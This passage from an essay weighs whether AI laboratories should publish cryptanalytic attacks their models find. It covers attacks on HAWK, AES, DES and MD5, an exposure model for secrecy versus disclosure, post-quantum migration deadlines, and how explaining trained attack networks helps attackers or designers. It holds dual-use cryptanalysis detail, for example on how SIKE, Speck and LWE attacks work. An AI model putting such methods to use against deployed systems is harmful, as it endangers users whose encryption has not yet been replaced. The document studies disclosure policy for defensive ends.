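The panel's caution seems wiser, because earlier attacks on patterned lattices advanced in stages. In 2009 Craig Gentry proposed a homomorphic encryption scheme based on lattices with k = 1. According to the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein pointed out weaknesses in the underlying problems in 2014, and other researchers developed the ideas. A 2025 paper by Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song then gave the details of a polynomial-time quantum attack on the standard form of Gentry's scheme. In June 2026 Bernstein asked whether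 such attacks would stay limited to k = 1. Five months later Anthropic's algorithm worked for every fixed k, though only when n is very large.

Attackers cannot yet run the published algorithm, but designers learn from it that larger blocks would add much less security against quantum computers than they had assumed. CIRG advises people who adopt the current standards to choose the highest security level their application can support, which for ML-KEM means a larger k.

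### Signs that an attack will carry over

The best predictor of whether an attack carries over is the feature it relies on. If every version of the scheme has that feature, as with SIKE's extra points or the symmetries in HAWK's lattice, a researcher should assume that the attack threatens the full version until somebody shows otherwise. If the attack works only because the secret is sparse or rounds have been removed, at least one obstacle to breaking the full version remains.

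A researcher can often test whether an attack carries over before publishing it by gradually restoring the scheme's strength, for example by making the secret denser, adding a round or reducing the data, and recording how much more computation the attack needs after each change. For Castryck and Decru's attack, a few runs at growing sizes would have been enough to show that SIKE was broken. If an attack is too slow to run twice, the researcher has to rely on a formula for the computation required, and should evaluate it at the deployed size with the hidden constants included.

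The remaining gap of 35 bits is a comfortable margin against better engineering, since moving factoring software to graphics processors gained at most about nine bits. The margin is less comfortable against a new idea like the one behind the HAWK attack.

Researchers can more easily judge whether an attack will carry over to deployed parameters when they understand how it works. For Guess + Verify, they know how to choose settings that will solve a given problem with high probability. Karenin and colleagues found no equivalent method for Cool & Cruel. A trained network is even harder to judge, because it can start to recover heavier secrets, and there is no formula for predicting how heavy a secret it will be able to recover.

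All of these signs are more useful for warning that an attack may carry over than for showing that it won't. In 1990, a careful reader of Biham and Shamir's paper could have correctly calculated that full DES was just beyond the reach of their method. About two years later, they extended the method to full DES.

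## Would others find the attack anyway, and can defenders move in time?

If an attack also works on the parameters people use, keeping it secret protects users only until an attacker finds it too, and only if users spend that time moving to something safer. The choice between publishing and withholding therefore depends on how fast others would find the attack and how fast defenders can replace the scheme.

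### What a paper adds for each side

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for deciding whether to publish AI research in general. They ask whether a result would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to guard against misuse.

Publishing an attack mostly helps attackers who could run it but couldn't have invented it. It does little for those who would have found it anyway or who lack the skill or computing power to use it. Working code, like the code that came with the HAWK paper, lets more people run the attack.

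How well defenders can respond depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, because a patch can reach most computers, but that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. Flaws in RSA or elliptic curves fall in between, because the replacement is ready but deploying it everywhere takes years.

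Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the common excuse that some other researcher will publish the result anyway. If every laboratory reasoned that way, all of them would publish results that each would have preferred to hold back. The excuse is especially weak when only a few laboratories have the strongest models, since they can agree on a shared policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026.

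### A simple model of exposure

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose hostile parties would rediscover a secret flaw at a steady average rate of r times a year, and replacing the scheme takes T years. Exposure is the time during which a hostile party knows the attack and people still use the scheme.

The chance that somebody hostile has found the flaw by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the whole migration gives the expected exposure under secrecy:

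exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With r = 0.5, which means one rediscovery every two years on average, and T = 4, the second term is (1 − 0.135) / 0.5 = 1.73. The expected exposure is 4 − 1.73, or about 2.3 years. If the finder publishes everything, attackers have the method from the first day and the exposure is T. The table assumes that defenders need two years if they know about the problem and four if nobody tells them. The last row shows the result if they are warned and still take four.

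| Policy | r | T | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Any | 2 years | 2.0 years |
| Stay silent | 0.5 | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| Stay silent | 0.1 | 4 years | 0.7 years |
| Warn, withhold the method | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.7 years |
| Warn, and the warning doubles r | 1 | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| Warn, r doubles, and defenders are slow | 1 | 4 years | 3.0 years |

Silence is much better than full publication at r = 0.1, but slightly worse at r = 0.5, because defenders migrate too slowly to make good use of the head start. The two policies are equal at an r of about 0.4, or one rediscovery every two and a half years.

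Issuing a warning without publishing the method works well if people act on it. Even if the warning doubles the rate of rediscovery, r, by telling attackers there is something to find, it is better than publication as long as the migration finishes within about three years. Saying nothing is better than a warning that people act on promptly only if r starts low and the warning raises it a lot. If r starts at 0.1, the warning would have to raise it nearly fivefold.

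Speeding up the migration also reduces exposure more than slowing down attackers does. When rT is small, exposure is roughly rT²/2, so halving the rate r halves the exposure, while halving the migration time T cuts it to about a quarter.

The steady rate is probably the least realistic assumption. As AI models improve, r should rise, so the formula understates the risk of long secrecy. The rate has to include leaks and theft as well as independent discovery. The formula also assumes nobody hostile has the attack at the start. If there is a 40% chance a foreign agency already has it, four years of silence at r = 0.1 gives about 2.0 years of expected exposure, the same as publishing.

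Another simplification makes publication look better than it is: the model counts a year in which any criminal can download the attack the same as a year in which only one intelligence agency has it. On the other hand, the model assumes that attackers can use a published method on the day it appears, which is too pessimistic if every key takes months of computing. It also assumes that all defenders finish at once, but in practice the exposed share shrinks as browsers, banks and hospitals each move.

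### How soon others find the same thing

The best-documented case of slow rediscovery is differential cryptanalysis, which Biham and Shamir used against DES. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that the IBM team that designed DES had known the method, called the "T attack" within the company, by 1974.

The IBM team used its secret knowledge of the attack to protect its own cipher, DES, which does much of its scrambling with eight lookup tables. For any given change in a table's input, there are 32 pairs of inputs that differ in that way, and the designers allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same change in the output. The pattern of differences an attacker is following therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of holding at each table it affects. IBM published the cipher but, after talks with the NSA, kept the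 reasons for its design secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

Outsiders took about 14 years to find the attack. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES at a meeting in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that the method worked on a variety of ciphers built like DES, as IBM had feared.

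A single wait of about 15 years would fit an r of roughly 0.07, but one case can't establish a rate, and this estimate counts only rediscoveries that became public. A foreign agency that found the method in 1980 would presumably have kept it secret too. The public discoveries also came close together, with three separate efforts in about two years after more than a decade with none. If rediscovery tends to happen once a field has the right tools, a long quiet period is weak evidence that the next year will be quiet too.

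Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret did little harm to users of DES, because IBM had built the defence into the cipher before anyone relied on it. It did more harm to other designers, such as those of FEAL, who couldn't guard against an attack they had never heard of. It also led many people to suspect a hidden trapdoor in DES, a suspicion Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel. A laboratory that finds a flaw in a scheme already in use can't protect users in advance as IBM did.

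Flame, spyware that security researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran, is a less reassuring case. It spread by posing as a Windows update, with a signature that its makers had forged using an MD5 collision. According to the Dutch research institute CWI, Marc Stevens, who helped make the forged certificate of 2008, found that Flame's makers had used an entirely new variant of the attack, not his own method as he had first assumed.

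Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, reconstructed much of the attack from the one forged certificate that survived. Their best fit takes about 2^49.3 runs of MD5's core function, or roughly 40,000 processor-core hours. The academic attack took about 2^44.6 runs, so Flame's makers did some 27 times as much work. Free software for the faster academic attack had been online since mid-2009, which suggests that Flame's makers already had their own version by then. According to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, Stevens thinks this is a reasonable assumption.

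If Flame's makers developed their attack without the MD5 team's improved method and code, then holding those back for months did nothing to stop Flame. But their discovery wasn't wholly independent, because it built on the MD5 collisions that researchers had published in 2004. CWI said in 2012 that the new variant had required world-class cryptanalysis. Fillinger and Stevens agreed that it took real expertise, but they found no techniques better than the published ones and several parts that were worse, so Flame's makers didn't have to be ahead of the academics to forge a Microsoft signature.

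Rediscovery in 2026 appears to be much faster. On 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic announced its attack on HAWK, an anonymous preprint described a different one. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, Hengyi Luo later posted it to NIST's mailing list, describing it as the work of GPT-5.6 with little human guidance. Luo's attack is weaker, leaving the attacker with a lattice problem in dimension 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Anthropic's. Still, two laboratories' models had found different attacks on the same scheme within weeks. NIST had publicly asked for closer study of the assumption behind HAWK, which may have led both efforts to examine it.

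The private discoveries are harder to interpret because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say in their joint statement whether they had separately found the same weaknesses. If they had, the second discovery came within months of the first, and an r of 2 would be plausible. Four years of silence would then mean 3.5 years of exposure. A warning followed by a two-year migration would mean 1.5 years, only half a year less than publishing everything. If the companies found different flaws, their discoveries are weaker evidence about how soon anybody would rediscover a particular one, though they suggest that there are several to find.

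Neither company counts as hostile, since both reported what they found to the government. The rate that matters is for laboratories that wouldn't report their findings, and both companies pointed out that American labs aren't the only ones. The companies' restrictions on customers can lower r only among people who depend on their models.

A lack of publications can also hint that results are being withheld. On 28 November, before any official warning, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) described speculation that AI laboratories were holding back dangerous results, based partly on the absence of cryptography from the areas of mathematics in which AI had recently produced published proofs. Cook also gave a reason for doubt, which is that proving a conjecture most experts already believe doesn't break any encryption, whereas an attack needs a new idea. That is a good reason to expect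 fewer attacks than proofs, but a model did supply the new idea needed for the HAWK attack.

### How long replacement takes

Flame is also evidence about T, because it exploited MD5 eight years after the first practical break. Many certificate authorities had stopped using MD5 voluntarily. Microsoft changed its rules for the rest in 2009, and the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, banned MD5 from new certificates in 2011. Microsoft had been moving its own signatures to better hash functions since at least 2008, but it overlooked a software licensing service that still signed licences with MD5. Flame's makers got their signature from that service.

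Windows also kept accepting old MD5 signatures so that older software would keep working. A migration is therefore complete only when devices refuse the old scheme, which can be long after most people have adopted the new one. Stevens (2013) observed that people generally keep using broken schemes long after they should have retired them. SHA-1 has lasted even longer than MD5. Researchers published the first attack on the full function in 2005, and NIST's deadline for phasing it out is the end of 2030.

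Replacing RSA and elliptic curves is a larger job. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, that requires the most important civilian federal systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, by White House budget director Vought (2026), gave agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems.

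The order's 2030 deadline covers only key exchange on the most important systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) overstates the change by saying that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The article also reports that Google has set itself a target of 2029.

The next table applies the model to these dates, assuming that the method stays secret unless somebody rediscovers it. T runs from December 2026 to the end of each target period.

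| Who and what | Target | T | Exposure at r = 0.1 | Exposure at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | First half of 2027 | 0.5 years | Under 0.1 years | Under 0.1 years |
| Google | 2029 | 3 years | 0.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Key US federal systems, key exchange | End of 2030 | 4 years | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Key US federal systems, signatures | End of 2031 | 5 years | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
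| Other US federal systems | 2035 | 9 years | 3.1 years | 7.0 years |

The two AI companies expect to finish their critical systems before the rest. Their target shows how quickly an organisation can hope to move when it knows the flaw, runs modern software and has plenty of engineers, but it is a poor guide for everyone else. The two years in the first model now look optimistic for a government, even with a warning.

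These are also targets, which organisations sometimes miss. *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, thought agencies were behind. Much of the work comes before anyone replaces a scheme. Vought's timetable gives agencies until some time in 2027 to list what they have, assess the risks and plan. They have until January 2030 just to support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol best suited to post-quantum key exchange.

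The government chose these dates with quantum computers in mind. Vought wrote that a machine able to break today's encryption might arrive in the coming decade. The December warning was about flaws that AI had already found. If an attacker can exploit them on ordinary computers, a timetable based on progress in quantum hardware is the wrong one.

Some measures take less time than a full migration. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggested in December that larger versions of established schemes, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap on systems that can't yet change. Longer keys help if the computation the attack needs rises steeply with key size, but the public doesn't know whether it does. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems have to use quantum-resistant schemes, so the number of old devices in those systems should stop growing.

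Organisations can also prepare for the next flaw while they deal with this one. Vought tells agencies to put the choice of scheme in a configuration file instead of building it into the program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release. He also wants devices that can reject outdated schemes, because an attacker may otherwise make two computers fall back on a weak one. Flame did something similar when it switched computers from an encrypted to an unencrypted connection to Windows Update.

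### Messages that somebody has already recorded

Even a fast migration can't protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. When a browser connects to a website, each side sends the other a public value. Each combines the value it receives with a private value of its own, and both arrive at the same secret, which they use to make an AES key for the session. An eavesdropper can record the public values along with the encrypted page. If somebody later finds a way to calculate a private value from a public one, the eavesdropper can work out the AES key and read the page.

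The website can switch to ML-KEM the next day, but this protects only new connections. Most modern systems delete the private values after each session, which prevents anyone from stealing them later but doesn't stop this attacker from calculating them. The owner of the message also can't add stronger encryption to a copy on somebody else's disk. With signatures, however, people can stop accepting the old scheme, after which forgeries will be rejected.

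The model can be adapted to messages that an eavesdropper has recorded. If a message has to stay private for S years and the method stays secret unless a hostile party finds it, the chance that one finds it within those S years is 1 − e^(−rS). At r = 0.1, that is about 10% for a message that has to stay private for one year, but 95% for a medical record that has to stay private for 30. For long-lived secrets, withholding the method mostly delays the loss. Migrating sooner protects more of them, since each month cut from the migration keeps a month of messages safe from this attack.

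This strengthens the case for an early warning to hospitals, embassies and others whose secrets stay sensitive for a long time. But the formula applies only if the eavesdropper kept the message and thinks it worth attacking, which may not be true of most people's old web traffic.

The federal timetable partly reflects the difference between messages and signatures. Key exchange is scheduled a year before signatures, and Vought tells agencies to prioritize systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030.

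He also lets agencies use a hybrid, which combines a post-quantum scheme with an older one so that an attacker has to break both. He describes it as an intricate stopgap that takes a lot of resources. A hybrid also protects recorded messages if somebody later finds a flaw in ML-KEM, but only if the older scheme holds. If the reports about 256-bit elliptic curves are right, those curves, which are usually paired with ML-KEM, may offer less protection than they used to, and an agency can't change the scheme protecting messages it has already sent.

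## Does explaining a trained model help attackers?

How quickly an attack spreads also depends on how well people understand it. Gohr published the trained networks that recognise round-reduced Speck, so anybody could run them, but at first researchers couldn't say exactly what the networks had learned. Interpretability researchers try to find out. An explanation might turn a network that works on one cipher into a written method that people can run without the network, adapt to other ciphers and improve.

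Some AI safety researchers worry more broadly that published research on how networks compute will help companies build more capable models of every kind, presumably including better codebreakers. The evidence on attack networks is more concrete, because cryptanalysts have explained several of them and then tried to use what they found.

### Reading a key from attention weights

A transformer gives each part of its input a weight, called an attention score, when it computes its output. PICANTE, the 2023 attack on LWE, uses these scores to find the secret. Only the entries of a that line up with a 1 in the secret affect b, so a network that has learned to predict b from a should give those entries higher scores. Li ran the trained network on 10,000 samples, added up the scores for each position, and guessed that the highest-scoring positions held the 1s. An attacker who doesn't know how many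 1s there are can try each number in turn.

PICANTE also kept SALSA's two older methods, which feed the network an input with a single nonzero entry or compare its predictions before and after one entry changes. After every 2 million training examples it tried all three methods, then combinations of their scores, and stopped as soon as one worked. The table adds up the successes. (Two methods sometimes succeeded at the same time, so some rows count a secret twice.)

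| Dimension | Secrets recovered | Attention scores | Single-entry inputs | Changed entries | Only by combining scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| 150 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 200 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 256 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 300 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 350 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Bassotto and colleagues write that the attention method can infer individual secret bits "with high confidence". That claim fits the results at dimensions 256 and 300 better than those at 350, where all the methods together recovered 8 of 35 secrets. Because each run stopped at the first success, we can't tell from the counts how many secrets PICANTE would have missed without attention scores.

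The attention method saved little computation. In dimension 350, all the recovery methods together took 8 minutes for every 105 minutes of training, while preparing the training data took about 1.2 million processor-hours. The attacker still has to start again for every new key, so this kind of explanation doesn't provide a general method.

An attacker can also tolerate a bad explanation, because a wrong guess fails the check against the original samples, whereas a designer needs a correct explanation to repair a scheme.

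### What Gohr's network had learned

A network trained on Speck learns a weakness that is the same for every key, so an explanation of it is more reusable than one that applies to a single key. Gohr found that his network used more than the difference between two ciphertexts. When he XORed the same random value into both, which leaves their difference unchanged, the network trained on five-round Speck still distinguished altered pairs from unaltered ones with 70.7% accuracy.

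In 2021 Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, worked out most of how the network recognized real pairs. They collected the pairs it was surest about and used the known keys to undo the last two rounds, which showed that 12 of the 32 bits in the difference usually had the same values from pair to pair. About 88% of all real pairs fit this pattern after three rounds, and the network accepted 99.3% of those. Since it accepted 90.4% of all real pairs, the pattern accounts for nearly all the real pairs it accepted.

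They then built a distinguisher without a neural network. It starts with a table, made from 10 million pairs, of how often each difference appears one round before the end. For each new pair, it tries all 4,096 values of the 12 relevant bits of the last round key. It partly undoes the last round with each value, looks up the resulting differences in the table and averages their frequencies. A high average means that the pair is probably real.

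This method was right 92.98% of the time at five rounds and 78.79% at six, which matches the network. At seven rounds its accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 61.6% for the network and 59.1% for the older calculation, so it recovers only about half of the network's advantage over that calculation. The researchers estimate that it also takes slightly less computation, since each pair needs about 2^13 one-round decryptions and as many table lookups, compared with about 2^17 multiplications for the network.

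So an explanation can turn an opaque network into a method people can follow, as feared. In this case attackers gained little, because Gohr's trained networks were already public and Benamira and colleagues presented no new key-recovery attack. Their finding about how to choose the difference between the two messages is more reusable. Cryptanalysts normally look for the difference with the most likely path through all the rounds. For five rounds of Speck, the best path has a probability of 2^−9, while the best path from Gohr's difference has a probability of only 2^−13. Yet a network trained on the more likely difference scored 75.9%, compared with 92.9% for Gohr's. Benamira and colleagues recommend choosing the difference with the most likely path through one or two fewer rounds, and anyone attacking a different cipher can follow that advice.

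### Explanations that led to stronger attacks

The clearest case of an explanation strengthening an attack involves the lightweight cipher SKINNY. In an integral attack, the victim encrypts a set of messages that covers every value of some chosen bits while the other bits stay fixed. After a few rounds, certain output bits XOR to zero over the whole set, whatever the key. In *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find such patterns and then explained them mathematically. The networks found good patterns that existing search programs had missed.

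The team used this to improve the search program. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* reports that the new program found the networks' patterns as well as longer ones that the networks had not found. With the explained patterns, the team recovered keys from 16 rounds of the version of SKINNY whose key is as long as its block, two rounds more than the previous best attack of its type. The full version has 32 or 40 rounds, depending on the block size, so the attack does not threaten its users. But the improved search needs no trained network, and other cryptanalysts have already built on the work. *Improving Neural-Inspired Integral Distinguishers via a Linear-Algebraic Approach* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of it with linear algebra.

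In *Generic Partial Decryption as Feature Engineering for Neural Distinguishers*, Bellini, Brunelli and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to ARADI, a 16-round cipher that the NSA designed for encrypting computer memory. They undid some of the cipher's last steps before giving the data to the network, so that it didn't have to learn to do this itself. The network helped them recover keys from five rounds in practice and from seven rounds with about 2^70 work. They then used what they had learned from the network to write a version of the five-round attack that works without it.

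Explaining a network doesn't always improve an attack. In *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction*, Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a known distinguisher for 18 of Speck128/128's 32 rounds. Its eight-round middle part starts from a chosen difference and ends with the XOR of a few bits selected by a mask. The team trained networks on those eight rounds and read out the masks the networks had learned. Several were much stronger than the one human cryptanalysts had picked, but they gave a considerably weaker result over all 18 rounds when the team added the last five.

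The human choice was better for the whole attack because it survived the later rounds, which the network had not been trained on. When the team steered training towards masks with few bits, the human choice appeared among the candidates in 9 of 30 runs, but the networks still relied mainly on other masks. Peyrin and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind have not yet clearly attacked more rounds than the best comparable classical methods.

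Theory can also improve the networks. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues used a theoretical approach to extend the neural distinguisher for Speck32/64 from eight rounds to nine, its first improvement since 2019.

### Modular arithmetic and power measurements

An explanation of how networks handle modular arithmetic could be more serious, because that arithmetic is SALSA's main obstacle. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers mod 113. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with the formulas for sines and cosines of sums. An angle returns to its start after a full turn, just as a remainder mod 113 returns to zero after 112. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied why networks learn such solutions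 when adding more than two numbers.

FRESCA, the 2024 version of SALSA, also placed remainders on a circle, which may have helped it reach dimension 1,024. The idea need not have come from interpretability research, since mathematicians have long drawn remainders this way. Nanda's network also had an easier problem because it was given the two numbers and their exact sum, while a network attacking ML-KEM has to determine which of 512 entries count, and by how much, from sums that contain errors. No published attack has used this understanding to recover a real ML-KEM key.

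Side-channel attacks use measurements of a device, such as its power consumption while it encrypts. Many chips split each sensitive value into random pieces, called masks (unrelated to the masks in Speck attacks), so that no single measurement reveals it. Neural networks can learn to combine the measurements and recover the key anyway. In 2025 Sengim Karayalçin, Marina Krček and Stjepan Picek examined such networks at the point in training where their performance suddenly improves, and recovered the secret masks from what the networks had learned.

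Testing laboratories need explanations of trained networks. A laboratory can use a network to find out that a chip leaks before it goes on sale, but the manufacturer also needs to know which operation leaks. An attacker might learn the same thing about a chip already in use. However, anyone with the trained network and a suitable chip already has a working attack, so the explanation would mainly help them attack chips of a different design.

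### What a designer can do with an explanation

Designers can see from the Speck explanation which choices left the pattern visible. Benamira and colleagues traced how the unpredictable bits move under the cipher's two rotations and found that these bits take three or four rounds to spread through the block. A designer could try other rotations and check whether the bits spread sooner. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since described what a Speck network learns in terms of the cipher's last addition, which narrows down where the leak occurs.

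An explanation can also help predict whether an attack will reach more rounds. About 88% of real pairs fit the 12-bit pattern after three rounds, 50% fit the corresponding pattern after four, and 7% fit the one after five. A random pair would fit once in 4,096 times, so real pairs still fit the five-round pattern about 280 times as often as random ones. A designer can see that the signal weakens quickly and work out how many rounds to add. Gohr's accuracy figures show the same decline but not its cause, and a better network might still raise them.

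Sometimes an explanation shows there is nothing new to worry about, as when Karenin and colleagues traced Cool & Cruel to an older attack. Benamira and colleagues had a similar result with a 16-bit toy version of AES, where their network reached 61.0% accuracy after three rounds and a simple table of differences reached 62.3%. For a variant of SKINNY, Zhang and colleagues found patterns that are the longest theoretically possible if the cipher mixes independent keys into its whole state. If a design meets that condition, a bigger network won't find a longer pattern of the same kind.

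I think these benefits outweigh the harm for attacks on reduced ciphers, because anyone can already train the network and the designer can learn from the explanation how to respond. The benefits would be smaller relative to the harm for a widely used cipher, where knowing which rotation to change doesn't help until millions of devices have been updated.

### The reasoning behind the AES attack

Anthropic published its July 2026 paper on seven-round AES with part of the model's chain of thought, the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. The excerpt covers the session in which the model found its main idea. The model reviews earlier agents' attempts and criticisms, then proposes and rejects several ways to transform the data. It then finds one that works, which it calls the Möbius Bridge, checks it with mathematics and code, and writes a report for later agents.

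A model's written account of its reasoning is easier to read than the inside of a network, but it can sound plausible while leaving out or misdescribing what the model computed. Interpretability researchers examine the computation itself and can test an explanation against it. Benamira and colleagues compared the decisions of their replacement for the network with the network's own and found that 97.6% agreed at five rounds. The AES attack can be judged without such a test, because whether the mathematics is right doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it.

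The chain of thought gives someone who wants to run the attack little that isn't already in the paper, but it might be more useful for finding the next attack. An idea that failed on AES could work on another cipher, and a rival laboratory could train its own model on the record of a successful search. The encouragement in Anthropic's published prompts, which can be passed on in one sentence, would also work on other ciphers.

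Releasing the reasoning was low-risk here because the attack is impractical and the paper already explained it. A laboratory that withheld the method of a serious attack would also have to withhold the chain of thought, since the main idea is written there in plain language. Publishing a trained network, by contrast, can give others the attack even if the owner keeps the explanation private.

### Does interpretability make models more capable?

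Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, considered the broader worry. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm that a network has learned, step by step. They describe three ways in which it could make AI more capable: a finding might improve a network directly, inspire someone else's design, or give engineers tools for testing changes faster. They knew of no direct improvement. They did find two papers whose authors named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. (An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier copy of the current word and predicts whatever followed it.)

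Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this record very reassuring. They expect better tools to help safety and capability about equally, so the lack of harm so far may only mean that the tools are weak. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, in which case several harmless papers are little evidence that the next one will be harmless. They recommend publishing low-risk work widely, and showing work that could greatly improve AI to a few trusted people first.

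The researchers they consulted disagreed. Nanda thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish, and that newcomers worried far too much. Stephen Casper pointed out that making a network easier to interpret often makes it perform worse. Lucius wanted to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and expected this level of understanding to carry a high risk of making AI far more capable. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared results only among its members.

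In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter argued for openness, saying that publishing helps interpretability more than capability because interpretability has far fewer researchers. Another replied that "it's all one tech tree", meaning that nobody can learn how to control a network without also learning how to improve it. A third quoted an argument that software tools get better when thousands of people use and fix them, so secrecy would leave interpretability with poor tools.

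Some safety researchers saw H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model design, as an advance that had come out of interpretability. A comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that this concern helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The commenter knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to the best models, but added that a single one could matter a great deal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more positive about interpretability's usefulness and credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of the disagreement arises because it counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability.

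None of this is a good reason to withhold an explanation of Gohr's network, which has about 100,000 adjustable numbers and classifies pairs of 32-bit blocks. Explaining it seems unlikely to help anyone build a better language model. An explanation of how Claude comes up with new attacks would deserve more caution, because a competitor might use it to train a stronger codebreaker, though it might also help a laboratory remove that ability from the models it sells.

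### An experiment that would measure the harm

There is very little direct evidence of harm. Two rounds of SKINNY are a real gain for attackers in principle, but none of these explanations has led to a published attack on a deployed system. A secret attack wouldn't appear in the literature, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether an explanation helps attackers more than it helps designers.

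Researchers could test this with language-model agents and ciphers that nobody uses. They could make variants of Speck32/64 by changing its two rotations, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, and discard any that are obviously weak. For each variant, they would train a network like Gohr's and explain it as Benamira and colleagues did. New variants are necessary because the agents' training data probably includes work on the original.

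Every agent would receive the trained network and its code. A random half would also receive the explanation, while the rest would receive an equally long general description of the cipher, so that extra text alone couldn't account for a difference in results. Some agents would try to recover a random key from a version of the cipher with one more round than the network's designers had managed to attack. Others would try to change the cipher so that a newly trained network did no better than chance, while slowing encryption as little as possible.

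Suppose that 30% of attacking agents succeed without the explanation and 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² = 90

agents, each working on a different variant. That is too many for human cryptanalysts but manageable for software. A few human teams could repeat part of the experiment to see whether people benefit in the same way.

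If the explanation helped the repairing agents at least as much as the attacking agents, researchers would have little reason to withhold such explanations. If it mainly helped the attacking agents, researchers could first publish the network's accuracy and the recommended change to the cipher, then add the explanation once designers had made the change.

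## Can a break be checked without publishing the method?

A laboratory that keeps an attack secret expects others to act on its word, as companies had to in December 2026. Secrecy would be easier to defend if outsiders could confirm that an attack is real and learn how serious it is without seeing the method.

| Kind of check | What it establishes | What it reveals about the method | Whom outsiders must trust |
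|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a key that an outsider made | The attack works at that size | Running time | Whoever made the key |
| Publish a machine-checked proof | A precisely worded theorem is true | Usually everything | The proof software and whoever worded the theorem |
| Publish a zero-knowledge proof | A secret program passed a public test | Whatever the test measures | Whoever wrote the test and the proof software |
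| Show the method to a panel | Experts believe it and have judged how serious it is | Nothing, unless a member talks | The panel and whoever chose it |
| Announce the result only | Nothing | That there is something to find | The finder |

### Recovering a key

A private key is easy to check even though it is hard to find, and the checker doesn't need to know how it was found. For an elliptic curve, the checker computes the public key from the claimed private key and sees whether it matches the target's public key.

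The HAWK attack that Anthropic released took about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that people who run such code can also choose the messages it has to sign.

A finder can also publish the recovered keys and withhold the attack code. In August 2026, Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, posted five secret keys from a contest on McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The contest's own scripts accepted the keys. Saarinen's slides, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), report that the fastest recovery took about three minutes on a laptop and the slowest under seven hours on a server. The slides also outline the method, but the keys would be equally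 good evidence without it.

The records are evidence only about those keys, though. The attack works on particular settings that the contest included to encourage research, and Saarinen doesn't present them as a threat to Classic McEliece, the version the standards body ISO has adopted.

An outsider can check a break by generating a key, sending the finder the public half and timing how long the finder takes to return the private half. A fresh key is safer than an old challenge, whose secret may have leaked. If the attack is on a signature scheme, the outsider can instead ask for a signature on a message of their choice, so the finder doesn't have to hand over the private key.

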